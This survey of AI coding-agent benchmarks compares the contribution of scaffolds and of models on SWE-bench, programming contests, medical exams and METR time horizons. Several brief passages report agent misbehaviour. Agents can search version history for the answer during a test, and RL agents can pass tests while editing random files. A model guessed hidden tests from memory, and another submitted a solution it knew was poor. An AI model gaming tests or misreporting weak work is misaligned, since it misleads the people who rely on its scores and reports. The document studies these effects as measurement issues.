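| Mid-2025 | o3 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 58.4% |
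| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 65% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 65% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 76.8% |

### The scaffold range and the model range

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o's scores ranged from 21.6% in mini-SWE-agent to 38.8% in Agentless, a difference of 17 points. Within mini-SWE-agent, scores ranged from 21.6% with GPT-4o to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, a difference of 55 points, or 43 if we stop at GPT-5. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to Agentless multiplied GPT-4o's odds of solving a task by 2.3, while staying in mini-SWE-agent and replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied the odds by 12.

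Using mini-SWE-agent makes the models' contribution look larger. Its developers wrote it in 2025, when models no longer needed much support, and GPT-4o scores lower in it than in scaffolds built for models of its generation. It is fairer to compare each model in its best scaffold. GPT-4o then scores 38.8%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the model in the highest entry by September 2025, scores 76.8%. That 38-point gain is still more than twice the range of GPT-4o's scores across scaffolds.

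The result is different if we start with retrieval. GPT-4 went from 2.8% with retrieval to 22.4% in SWE-agent. GPT-4o in mini-SWE-agent starts from almost the same place, 21.6%, and better models account for the rise from there to 76.8%:

| Step on Verified | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from retrieval to SWE-agent | +19.6 | +2.3 |
| From GPT-4 in SWE-agent to GPT-4o in mini-SWE-agent | −0.8 | −0.05 |
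| From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, both in mini-SWE-agent | +55.2 | +2.5 |

By this count, the change of scaffold produced about a quarter of the gain in points and about half of the gain in log-odds. These shares depend on the order of the changes, as in the invented example earlier, and the scaffold changed first here. Calculating the shares in the opposite order would require the score of a 2025 model in the 2023 retrieval scaffold, which nobody seems to have tested. A strong model might do fairly well there when the search found the right file, but it would fail when the search didn't, so the loop would probably still be valuable.

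How much a scaffold helped therefore depends on what it replaced. Giving the model tools and letting it act repeatedly made an enormous difference in early 2024. ReAct had already described that basic idea in 2022, and Auto-GPT had made it famous in 2023. Later changes to scaffolds produced smaller gains, and much of what they added became unnecessary.

A comparison of SWE-agent with its much simpler successor suggests why. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran GPT-4o and o3 in SWE-agent on this benchmark:

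| Score on Verified | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 21.6% |
| o3 | 49.8% | 58.4% |

The special commands seem to have helped GPT-4o by about 6 points and hurt o3 by about 9. An interface that prevents a weak model's mistakes may hinder a stronger one that can use the ordinary command line. The evidence is thin, because different organisations produced the two columns of scores, with different versions of GPT-4o and perhaps other settings. With 500 problems, chance can also move a score near 50% by about 4 points either way.

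Scores for newer models mostly differ less between scaffolds. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, which collects results without making their origin clear, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 78.2% in SWE-agent, 77.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 79% in OpenHands, another open-source scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 76%, 68.4% and 74.6% respectively. If these figures are right, the choice of scaffold could still change a score by several points in late 2025, but it hardly mattered for the strongest model in the list. All three scaffolds give the model a loop and a command line, so the similar scores don't show that a model could do without those.

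Extra inference can look like a gain from a scaffold on SWE-bench too. OpenLM lists GPT-5 at 72.5% in OpenHands with high reasoning and at 65% in mini-SWE-agent with medium reasoning, so the 7.5-point difference combines the effects of the scaffold and the longer reasoning.

### What developers got from the next model

The leaderboards also show what happened when many developers each built their own scaffold around the same model. Martinez and Franch's two studies give these figures for Verified:

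| Model | Entries | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 27% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 51.6% | 62.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10 | 71% | 76.8% |

A team with an ordinary scaffold could usually match the best result from the previous model by switching to the next one. The median entry with Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the best entry with GPT-4o by 13 points. The median with Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost equalled the best entry that used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the median with Claude 4 Sonnet was higher than the best with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

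This comparison is less controlled than the one in mini-SWE-agent, because teams that used later models also had more time to improve their scaffolds and copy good ideas. The model labels are also imprecise. "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" covers both the June and October versions, which differed by 16 points in Anthropic's tests, so some of the spread in scores among its 15 entries comes from the model. The better of the two entries labelled GPT-4o mini scored 64.6%, far above any entry for the larger GPT-4o, which suggests that some labels are wrong or leave out a second model.

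The 2025 study by Martinez and Franch also classified the scaffolds by design. They ranged from a single model without an agent loop to teams of agents, and no architecture was consistently best. Combining models didn't clearly help among the top entries either. The best entry that combined models used four and scored 76.4%, slightly below the best entry with Claude 4 Sonnet alone. Combinations had been more useful before Claude 4. In one ByteDance entry, three models wrote patches and OpenAI's o1 chose among them. It scored 70.4% in May 2025, more than any entry that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone.

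Small groups did contribute, as Herd and Fowler had predicted. Companies with fewer than 50 employees submitted 52 of the 212 entries, more than any other kind of organisation except single universities. One of them, Refact.ai, reached 74.4% in June 2025 with an agent that used Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini. Even when a small company wrote the scaffold, the top scores depended on models that only a few large developers could train. Two individual developers also submitted entries to Lite and scored about 30%. Both built on Moatless, an open-source framework, so published scaffold code helped people who couldn't have built everything alone.

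Better models include those with better post-training. For example, Meta's researchers used reinforcement learning to train a version of Llama 3 to repair issues, and it scored 41.2% on SWE-bench Verified, above GPT-4o's best score.

### Flawed tests and contamination

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, flawed tests and contamination, which affect the comparison between models and scaffolds differently.

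OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the solution. For example, one test for the code checker Pylint loads a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a correct repair with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

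If all 82 problems were impossible, an agent that resolved everything else would score about 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so the leading models' scores had little room to rise, and a real improvement in a model or scaffold would hardly have shown. GPT-4o, at 39% or below, was far below this limit. Faulty tests of this kind make the gain from GPT-4o to the models of late 2025 look too small, so they can't explain why the models' contribution looks so large. Tests can also be too lenient and accept wrong patches, which raises scores, but nothing suggests that this raises newer models' scores by tens of points more than older models'.

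Contamination is more serious, because it can inflate the share of improvement credited to better models. The issues and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every problem in the set, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the human programmer's fix or the problem's exact wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

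GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a new setting named `edit_only`. The issue didn't specify this setting, so a programmer working from the issue alone would not have known to add it. The model's reasoning included details of the setting from a later version of Django and a guess that the hidden tests would check for it.

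When we change only the scaffold, the model has the same memorized solutions in both runs, so contamination doesn't directly create a gain. But contamination may make the scaffold look less important, because tools for searching the project help less when the model can already identify the file containing the bug from its training data.

It is hard to say how much contamination inflates the models' share, because OpenAI published striking examples but no estimate of how many solved problems depended on memory. The 31 nearly impossible problems are worth 6 points. If Claude Opus 4.5 gained that many points from memory, removing them would shrink its lead over GPT-4o in mini-SWE-agent from 55 points to 49. For the lead to fall to 17 points, the gap between GPT-4o's scaffolds, Claude would have to have solved 190 more of the 500 problems (38 points) from memory than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o probably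 remembered some solutions too, since OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on text from the internet were probably contaminated already. A difference of 190 problems seems unlikely, but OpenAI's examples can't rule it out.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with stricter protection against contamination, don't establish how much contamination affects scores on Verified. Codesota reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 score above 70% on Verified but only about 23% on Pro. The two sets contain different problems, so the drop may largely reflect harder tasks. To measure contamination, we would also need to know how much GPT-4o's score drops.

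Some agents may also find the answer during the test, because a project's version history can contain the later fix and an agent with a command line can search it. Epoch AI prevents this in its own runs by deleting the history that postdates each issue and blocking network access. Without such precautions, a simple scaffold with an unrestricted command line could benefit more than Agentless, whose fixed steps don't include searching the history.

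Scores from after 2025 are even harder to interpret. By September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in mini-SWE-agent. With only 15 problems unsolved, the model must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty. Either many of those problems were more solvable than the reviewers thought, or the model supplied details that the issues didn't contain. By contrast, GPT-4's rise from 2.8% to 22.4% in early 2024 can't be due to different training data, because both scaffolds used the same model.

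## Training models to act: reasoning models and reinforcement learning, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, developers increasingly trained models to plan, check their own work and use tools. They had previously relied on scaffolds to make models do these things. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought without being prompted to. Developers then applied similar training to tasks that require many actions, such as fixing software and researching a question on the web.

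### How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes one such project in detail. Together AI, a cloud-computing company, and a research project called Agentica started with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on about 4,500 software problems, leaving out the projects that SWE-bench Verified draws on. The scaffold offered four tools: the command line, a search, a file editor and a command for submitting the work. Training repeated this cycle:

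1. The model attempts 64 problems, eight times each. Its outputs are partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs the project's tests on the edited code. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the selected tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the better attempts, and less likely to write what it wrote in the worse ones.

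The usual method for the third step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the same problem, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The advantage applies to everything the model wrote during the attempt, but not to the text the tools returned. DeepSWE used a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

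If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It can therefore learn only from problems it already solves sometimes, but not always. Together AI tried two other sets of problems and saw little improvement, often because every attempt at a problem failed. The improvement reinforcement learning can add therefore depends on how good the model was beforehand.

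The reward depends only on the final code, but training can still change how the model works. Suppose the model ran the project's existing tests in both successful attempts and in few of the failures. Training then makes it more likely to run tests, and to repeat everything else it did in those two attempts. Some of those actions were irrelevant, but over thousands of problems the habits that help will appear in successful attempts more often than they would by chance.

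Together AI observed that DeepSWE began to consider unusual inputs and to look for the project's own tests before submitting. The model wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning when locating a bug, but only 100 to 200 for a routine step such as running a script. Agentless had enforced a comparable procedure with a fixed program. Together AI presents these observations as anecdotes, so we don't know how consistent the habits were.

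Training can also teach bad habits. An agent might fix a bug in ten steps, then edit random files, and still pass the tests. To avoid rewarding this, Together AI ignored attempts that ran out of time, steps or context, and counted only those the agent chose to submit.

Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* that their model ran fewer tests as training went on, although it had a testing tool and the scaffold included reminders to use it. They changed the scaffold so that the tool for preparing a patch ran the relevant tests automatically.

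For many tasks, no program can check the result. OpenAI had this problem with deep research, an agent released in February 2025 that browses the web and writes reports. OpenAI's system card, *deep research*, says the model learned to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python code through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Some tasks had known answers, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A second model graded both kinds. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing deep research*, calls this end-to-end training and says the model learned to plan through it.

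In *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the product's two leads, one of them predicts that reinforcement learning will probably be critical to building the most powerful agents. These accounts explain how OpenAI trained the agent, but to measure how much the training added, we would need scores from the same scaffold before and after it.

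### Scores before and after training in one scaffold

DeepSWE's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2% in the same scaffold after 200 training steps, which took six days on 64 specialised chips. Together AI then ran the trained model 16 times on each problem and selected one patch, using tests written by one model and a second model trained to recognise correct patches. This raised the score to 59%.

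Reinforcement learning therefore added 19 points and selection added 17. Selection needs at least 16 times as much computation on every problem, whereas training is done only once. Still, this elaborate scaffold nearly doubled the trained model's odds of success. Selection could in principle have done better, because at least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 71% of the problems.

Two projects from 2026 found smaller gains from reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and much smaller model. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had already trained to imitate stronger models' transcripts.

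| Model | Scaffold | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (DeepSWE) | R2E-Gym | 23% | 42.2% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | mini-SWE-agent | 42.2% | 47.8% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, after imitation | mini-SWE-agent | 64.3% | 67.5% | 1.2 |

The models had very different starting points. Qwen3.5-9B started at DeepSWE's final score, though in a different scaffold and with less than a third of the parameters. Qwen3.5-9B's developer may already have trained it on similar work. In Orchard, the model had already learned through imitation much of what reinforcement learning might otherwise have added. The last two rows therefore measure the effect of an extra round of training, which understates the difference between a model trained for agentic work and one with no such training.

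### Engineered selection and trained checking in programming contests

OpenAI compared a hand-built strategy with further training in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The hand-built system, o1-ioi, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants have ten hours to solve six programming problems. OpenAI had given the reasoning model o1 further reinforcement learning on programming and put it in this scaffold:

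1. The model writes 10,000 programs for each part of a problem.
2. It also writes programs that generate 256 random test inputs, and others that check whether these inputs are valid.
3. The scaffold runs the candidates on the inputs and groups those that give identical outputs.
4. It ranks the groups using a trained scoring model and the test results, with weights that OpenAI had tuned on earlier Olympiads.
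5. It submits up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, beginning with the hardest parts.

OpenAI later tested o3, which was trained with much more reinforcement learning, on the same problems without most of this scaffolding. The model wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, and the scaffold submitted the 50 that took the most computation to write. A gold medal required about 360 of 600 points.

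| Model | How the scaffold chose submissions | Points |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 by the engineered strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection, with 10,000 submissions allowed | 362 |
| o3 | 50 with the most computation | 396 |

The engineered strategy added 57 points to o1-ioi's score. Allowing 10,000 submissions per problem made selection among o1-ioi's programs almost unnecessary, yet it still scored lower than o3 did with 50 submissions. Even near-perfect selection would therefore not have closed the gap, so many of o3's programs must have been better to begin with.

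One reason may be that o3 learned to check its own work. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared their outputs on small inputs. The o1-ioi scaffold also tested programs on generated inputs, but o3 tested while writing a solution, so it could correct mistakes instead of only discarding bad programs. This fits Habryka's 2023 prediction about end-to-end training.

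On CodeForces, a website that holds programming contests and rates the participants, the extra training on programming raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807, and the engineered strategy raised it to 2214. At that stage, this scaffolding had added three times as many points as the extra training. About 70% of its gain came from a simple rule that rejected any program that failed the problem's public tests. An early version of o3 then reached 2724 without the strategy, so changing the model added more than the entire strategy had.

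OpenAI attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning, but the version of o3 tested on the Olympiad was also trained on more recent data, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of reinforcement learning alone. The model could win gold without the engineered strategy, but OpenAI did not report a score for o3 with it, so we don't know whether the strategy would have helped.

Whether a model has been trained to use tools also affects which scaffolds it can use. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files with tools, so it tested the model on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, a scaffold whose fixed steps don't depend on those skills.

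### Medprompt and the falling value of prompts

Prompting changed in a similar way. In 2023 Microsoft researchers built Medprompt, a procedure for answering multiple-choice medical questions with GPT-4. It searches a database for similar questions and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning GPT-4 has written for each. It then runs the prompt several times with the answer options in different orders and takes a majority vote.

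*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) compared Medprompt with o1-preview on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 90.2%. With a plain prompt and no examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% and cost less to run.

Public exam questions may appear in a model's training data, so the team used Japan's national medical exam from February 2024, which was held after o1's training cutoff. In Japanese, o1-preview scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. On a set of clinical knowledge questions, however, Medprompt scored higher, with 95.8% compared with 93.6% for o1-preview.

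Improvements other than reasoning training may also have made the new model better. GPT-4o, which lacked that training, scored 84.4% on MedQA with a plain prompt, up from 78.9% for the original GPT-4.

The parts of Medprompt had different effects on o1-preview. OpenAI advised against asking for a chain of thought, since the model already wrote one. Adding five solved examples lowered its MedQA score, and examples made results slightly worse on average across the benchmarks, but majority voting improved the score on every benchmark. Prompts could still influence how long the model reasoned, and telling it to take more time made it more accurate.

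*Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (2024) found a similar pattern in programming. The small reasoning model o1-mini scored 93.9% on code generation with a plain prompt, and prompting techniques added little or nothing. GPT-4o gained more from those techniques and often beat o1-mini when using them. Prompting could therefore still sometimes make up for missing reasoning training, at least against a small reasoning model. When techniques helped, most of the gain came from running the code and showing the model the result.

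Chain-of-thought prompts have also become less useful for models not sold as reasoning models. According to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), asking models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason step by step now improves their answers only modestly, far less than early papers reported. The paper attributes this to instruction tuning, after which models often reason in steps without being asked. When worked examples still help, the paper attributes the improvement more to their relevance to the question than to the reasoning they contain.

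*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared prompts for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the GSM8K math problems and concluded that the best prompting strategy changes as models improve. A prompt tuned for one model can therefore be useless, or even harmful, with the next.

### What the scaffold still supplies

A trained model still needs a scaffold to carry out its actions, such as running a test or opening a web page. The scaffold can also run the model many times and compare the results, which a model can't do within a single attempt. This is why majority voting helped o1-preview and selection helped DeepSWE. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a scaffold much like o1-ioi's on the 2025 Olympiad. The scaffold generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks them and submits from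 the groups in turn. With it, gpt-oss-120b became the first open model to reach a gold-medal score at that contest.

So engineered selection was still useful after o3 for developers without access to the strongest model, who could make up some of the difference with computation and a good scaffold. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a scaffold that repeatedly revises the model's solutions.

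Scaffolds mattered for office work too. The Orchard project trained a model as a personal assistant for tasks such as email and scheduling. The model completed 59.6% of the test tasks at least once in three tries with a simple scaffold, and 73.9% when Peng and colleagues ran it in a stronger one called ZeroClaw.

### Gains that belong to the model and the scaffold together

Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks needs a scaffold, because the model has to take actions during training. DeepSWE was trained with the same four tools it used in the test, so some of its 19-point gain may come from familiarity with those tools rather than skill at repairing software.

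Tang and colleagues measured this with a grid like the one described at the start of this reference. They improved the scaffold while they trained Qwen3.5-9B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts of the attempts, looked for recurring problems and wrote new tools and automatic reminders. The team kept a change only if it raised either the success rate or the share of attempts usable for training, without lowering the other. They trained a second copy of the model in plain mini-SWE-agent, and then tested both copies with and without the new tools:

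| Score on SWE-bench Verified | Plain scaffold | With the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained in the plain scaffold | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| Model trained with the new tools | 52.8% | 57.6% |

The tools added 2.0 points for the model that had never used them and 4.8 points for the model that had trained with them. The 2.8-point difference is a joint gain that neither the tools nor the training would have produced alone. The pattern was the same on two other sets of software problems, where removing the tools lowered the second model's scores by 7.7 and 4.7 points. The joint gain was statistically significant across the three sets combined.

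However, most of the improvement remained after the team removed the tools. The complete system scored 15.4 points higher than the original model's 42.2% in the plain scaffold, and 10.6 of those points remained without the tools. The second model also did no worse in the plain scaffold than the model trained in it. These figures come from one small model and a single training run for each version, and a larger model might need the tools less.

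The same experiment shows how a model can learn from a scaffold's advice and keep the benefit once the advice is removed. During training, both copies received written hints that explained which repair strategy suited a problem and why, but didn't name the files or give any code. Without the hints at test time, the copy in the plain scaffold still scored 52.2%. A model trained without hints scored 47.8%, despite making twice as many training attempts.

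Hints that nearly gave away the answer had the opposite effect. They raised the success rate during training, but the model then scored only 45.4% without them. The hints had let it skip finding the faulty code and deciding how to change it, so it had learned less about doing either by itself.

### Moving a trained model to an unfamiliar scaffold

Large drops are common when a model moves to a scaffold it did not train in. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four open models that other groups had trained to repair software, mostly by imitating transcripts. They ran each in OpenHands, Claude Code, the open-source agent OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, along with the two models from which developers had made them:

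| Score on SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model, trained on OpenHands transcripts, lost 29 points in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego nearly failed in OpenCode because it wrote its tool requests in a format OpenCode couldn't read. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the differences in scores between scaffolds, since the original models' scores varied less. They suspect that each trained model had learned one scaffold's way of planning.

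Their conclusion depends partly on measuring the drop in points, because the original models had fewer points to lose. Moving from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent divided the original Qwen3-32B's odds of success by 4.7, compared with 3.3 for SERA, 1.8 for SWE-Lego and 5.5 for Nex-N1. The Nebius model does fit their account, since its odds were divided by 3.9 and its original model's by 2.1. Some of the trained models' drop in mini-SWE-agent therefore had nothing to do with the training.

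The trained models also beat the originals in 15 of the 16 combinations in the table. In mini-SWE-agent, the Nebius model scored 20.4%, far below its 49.7% in OpenHands but still above the untrained model's 14.0%. Training usually improved the models in every scaffold, and most in a familiar one.

*SKT* (2026) found the same when it trained models to follow skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of task. Training on transcripts from a different scaffold than the one used in the test improved scores by 4.35 to 9.86 points in all four comparisons, and training on transcripts from the test scaffold improved them more.

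How much a model's score drops in an unfamiliar scaffold can depend on which scaffold it trained in. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) trained models on transcripts from versions of SWE-agent and OpenHands. Every switch lowered the scores, but models trained in OpenHands lost much more when run in SWE-agent than models trained in SWE-agent lost when run in OpenHands.

Reinforcement learning may transfer to new scaffolds better than imitation does. *CoTrace* (2026) ran three versions of one model on SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold it had not used for training. The original resolved 34.7% of the problems, the version trained by imitation 24.7%, and the version trained by reinforcement learning 36.7%. The imitation-trained version produced no patch on 155 of the 300 problems. In the scaffold used for its training, it produced patches far more often and resolved 35.0%.

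*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also found that imitation transferred badly. In one unfamiliar scaffold, a model trained by imitation produced a valid submission for only 17.7% of machine-learning tasks, compared with 83.9% for a model trained with the paper's method in synthetic environments.

Imitation trains a model to reproduce another agent's transcripts, including the details of one scaffold's commands. Reinforcement learning changes how often the model does things it already does. This could explain why imitation is more fragile, but the version trained with reinforcement learning in *CoTrace* may simply have changed less. On a separate set of 89 command-line tasks, it solved only about one more than the original model.

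Training models in several scaffolds hasn't yet reliably solved this problem. Nex-N1, which was trained on transcripts in various formats, did equally well in OpenHands and Claude Code but lost more than 20 points in each of the other two scaffolds tested. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four scaffolds. The average gain in those four was 0.48 points with one way of calculating the advantage and 0.77 with another. In a fifth scaffold that wasn't used in training, the gain was close to zero with both.

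The model improved so little in the scaffolds it was trained in that the experiment provides little evidence about transfer. It resolved only about 6% of the problems on average, which left few successes to reinforce. For a model this weak, the scaffold mattered much more than the training. Across all versions of the model, the average score was 2.1% in Aider, an open-source coding assistant, and 9.3% in OpenHands.

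## The same model under different scaffolds, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 several groups ran the same model in different scaffolds to check whether the choice of scaffold still mattered much now that developers were training models to plan and use tools. Some found almost no difference in accuracy, while others found that scaffolds mattered about as much as models. On one set of puzzle games, a different way of handling memory raised a model's score by more than 35 points.

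### METR's time horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. METR runs the agent on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and fits this curve to its successes and failures:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

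Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%.

METR (2026) published new estimates in January, based on 228 tasks. These are some of them:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
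| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

The time horizon grew 91-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. It grew 25-fold even if we compare the top of GPT-4's interval with the bottom of Claude's.

The first and last models in the table ran in similar scaffolds, so this growth probably didn't come from METR giving newer models more elaborate ones. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in METR's version of ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results. GPT-4 ran in Modular, a scaffold on METR's older evaluation software, Vivaria, which METR describes as very similar to ReAct. GPT-5 ran in a more complicated scaffold, Triframe. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR tries each new model on a small set of development tasks before choosing an appropriate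 scaffold. The table therefore compares models in scaffolds that suited them reasonably well, which is fairer to old models than running them all in a scaffold written for new ones.

METR has since moved from Vivaria to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. The prompts and other details changed too, so METR ran five models in both systems on the same tasks:

| 50% time horizon in minutes | Vivaria | Inspect |
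|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR considered reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. But the largest difference, for GPT-4o, was only a factor of 1.5. When METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the new set of tasks, each model's estimates were almost the same in both systems.

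In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. It had penalized large values of *β*, which made every curve too shallow. This overestimated the task length at the 50% point for strong models and tended to underestimate it for weak ones. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell by the full 20%, it would be 256 minutes, or 73 times GPT-4's original estimate.

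METR also found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent time horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the task lengths may inflate the longest time horizons by a similar amount, though METR is very unsure about this. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, so METR had to estimate how long the others take. Even if we reduce Claude's time horizon by 20%, then by 35%, then by another 30%, it is still about 33 times GPT-4's, so most of the growth must come from better models, including their post-training.

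### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

Some readers suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds understated what the models could do. Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex, which they had optimised for their own models. In February 2026 METR tested whether this made a difference, by comparing these scaffolds with the ones it had already used for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5:

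| Scaffold | How it works | Model tested |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | A plain loop of actions and results | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Code | A loop that can start other agents to search the code or plan, with a long prompt that recommends to-do lists | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Triframe | Before every action, one call to the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out the best-rated action | GPT-5 |
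| Codex | A loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files and a longer prompt | GPT-5 |

METR compared the scaffolds using a bootstrap, which recalculated the time horizons on random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, allowing repeats. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably better for GPT-5, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

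These percentages indicate which scaffold probably did better, but not by how much. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so the test could easily have missed a gain of 20%. The result is better evidence against a large advantage for the companies' scaffolds. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements either.

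METR checked whether it had given Claude Code too few tokens. Both scaffolds had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt with Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off by that point. METR raised the limit to 32 million, but the preliminary estimate barely changed.

The test may also have been unfair to the companies' scaffolds in other ways. METR used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that might be much better at using Codex, though the METR researcher doubted it would more than double the time horizon. METR also thought small changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up early, could make them moderately better.

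More importantly, people usually check on Claude Code and Codex during a task, while METR's agents had to finish alone. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering a next step, such as saving its changes to the project's history, although there was no user to accept. In one Claude Code run, Claude Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan to the end, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The results may therefore be a poor measure of how useful these products are to a programmer who can answer questions and reject a bad plan.

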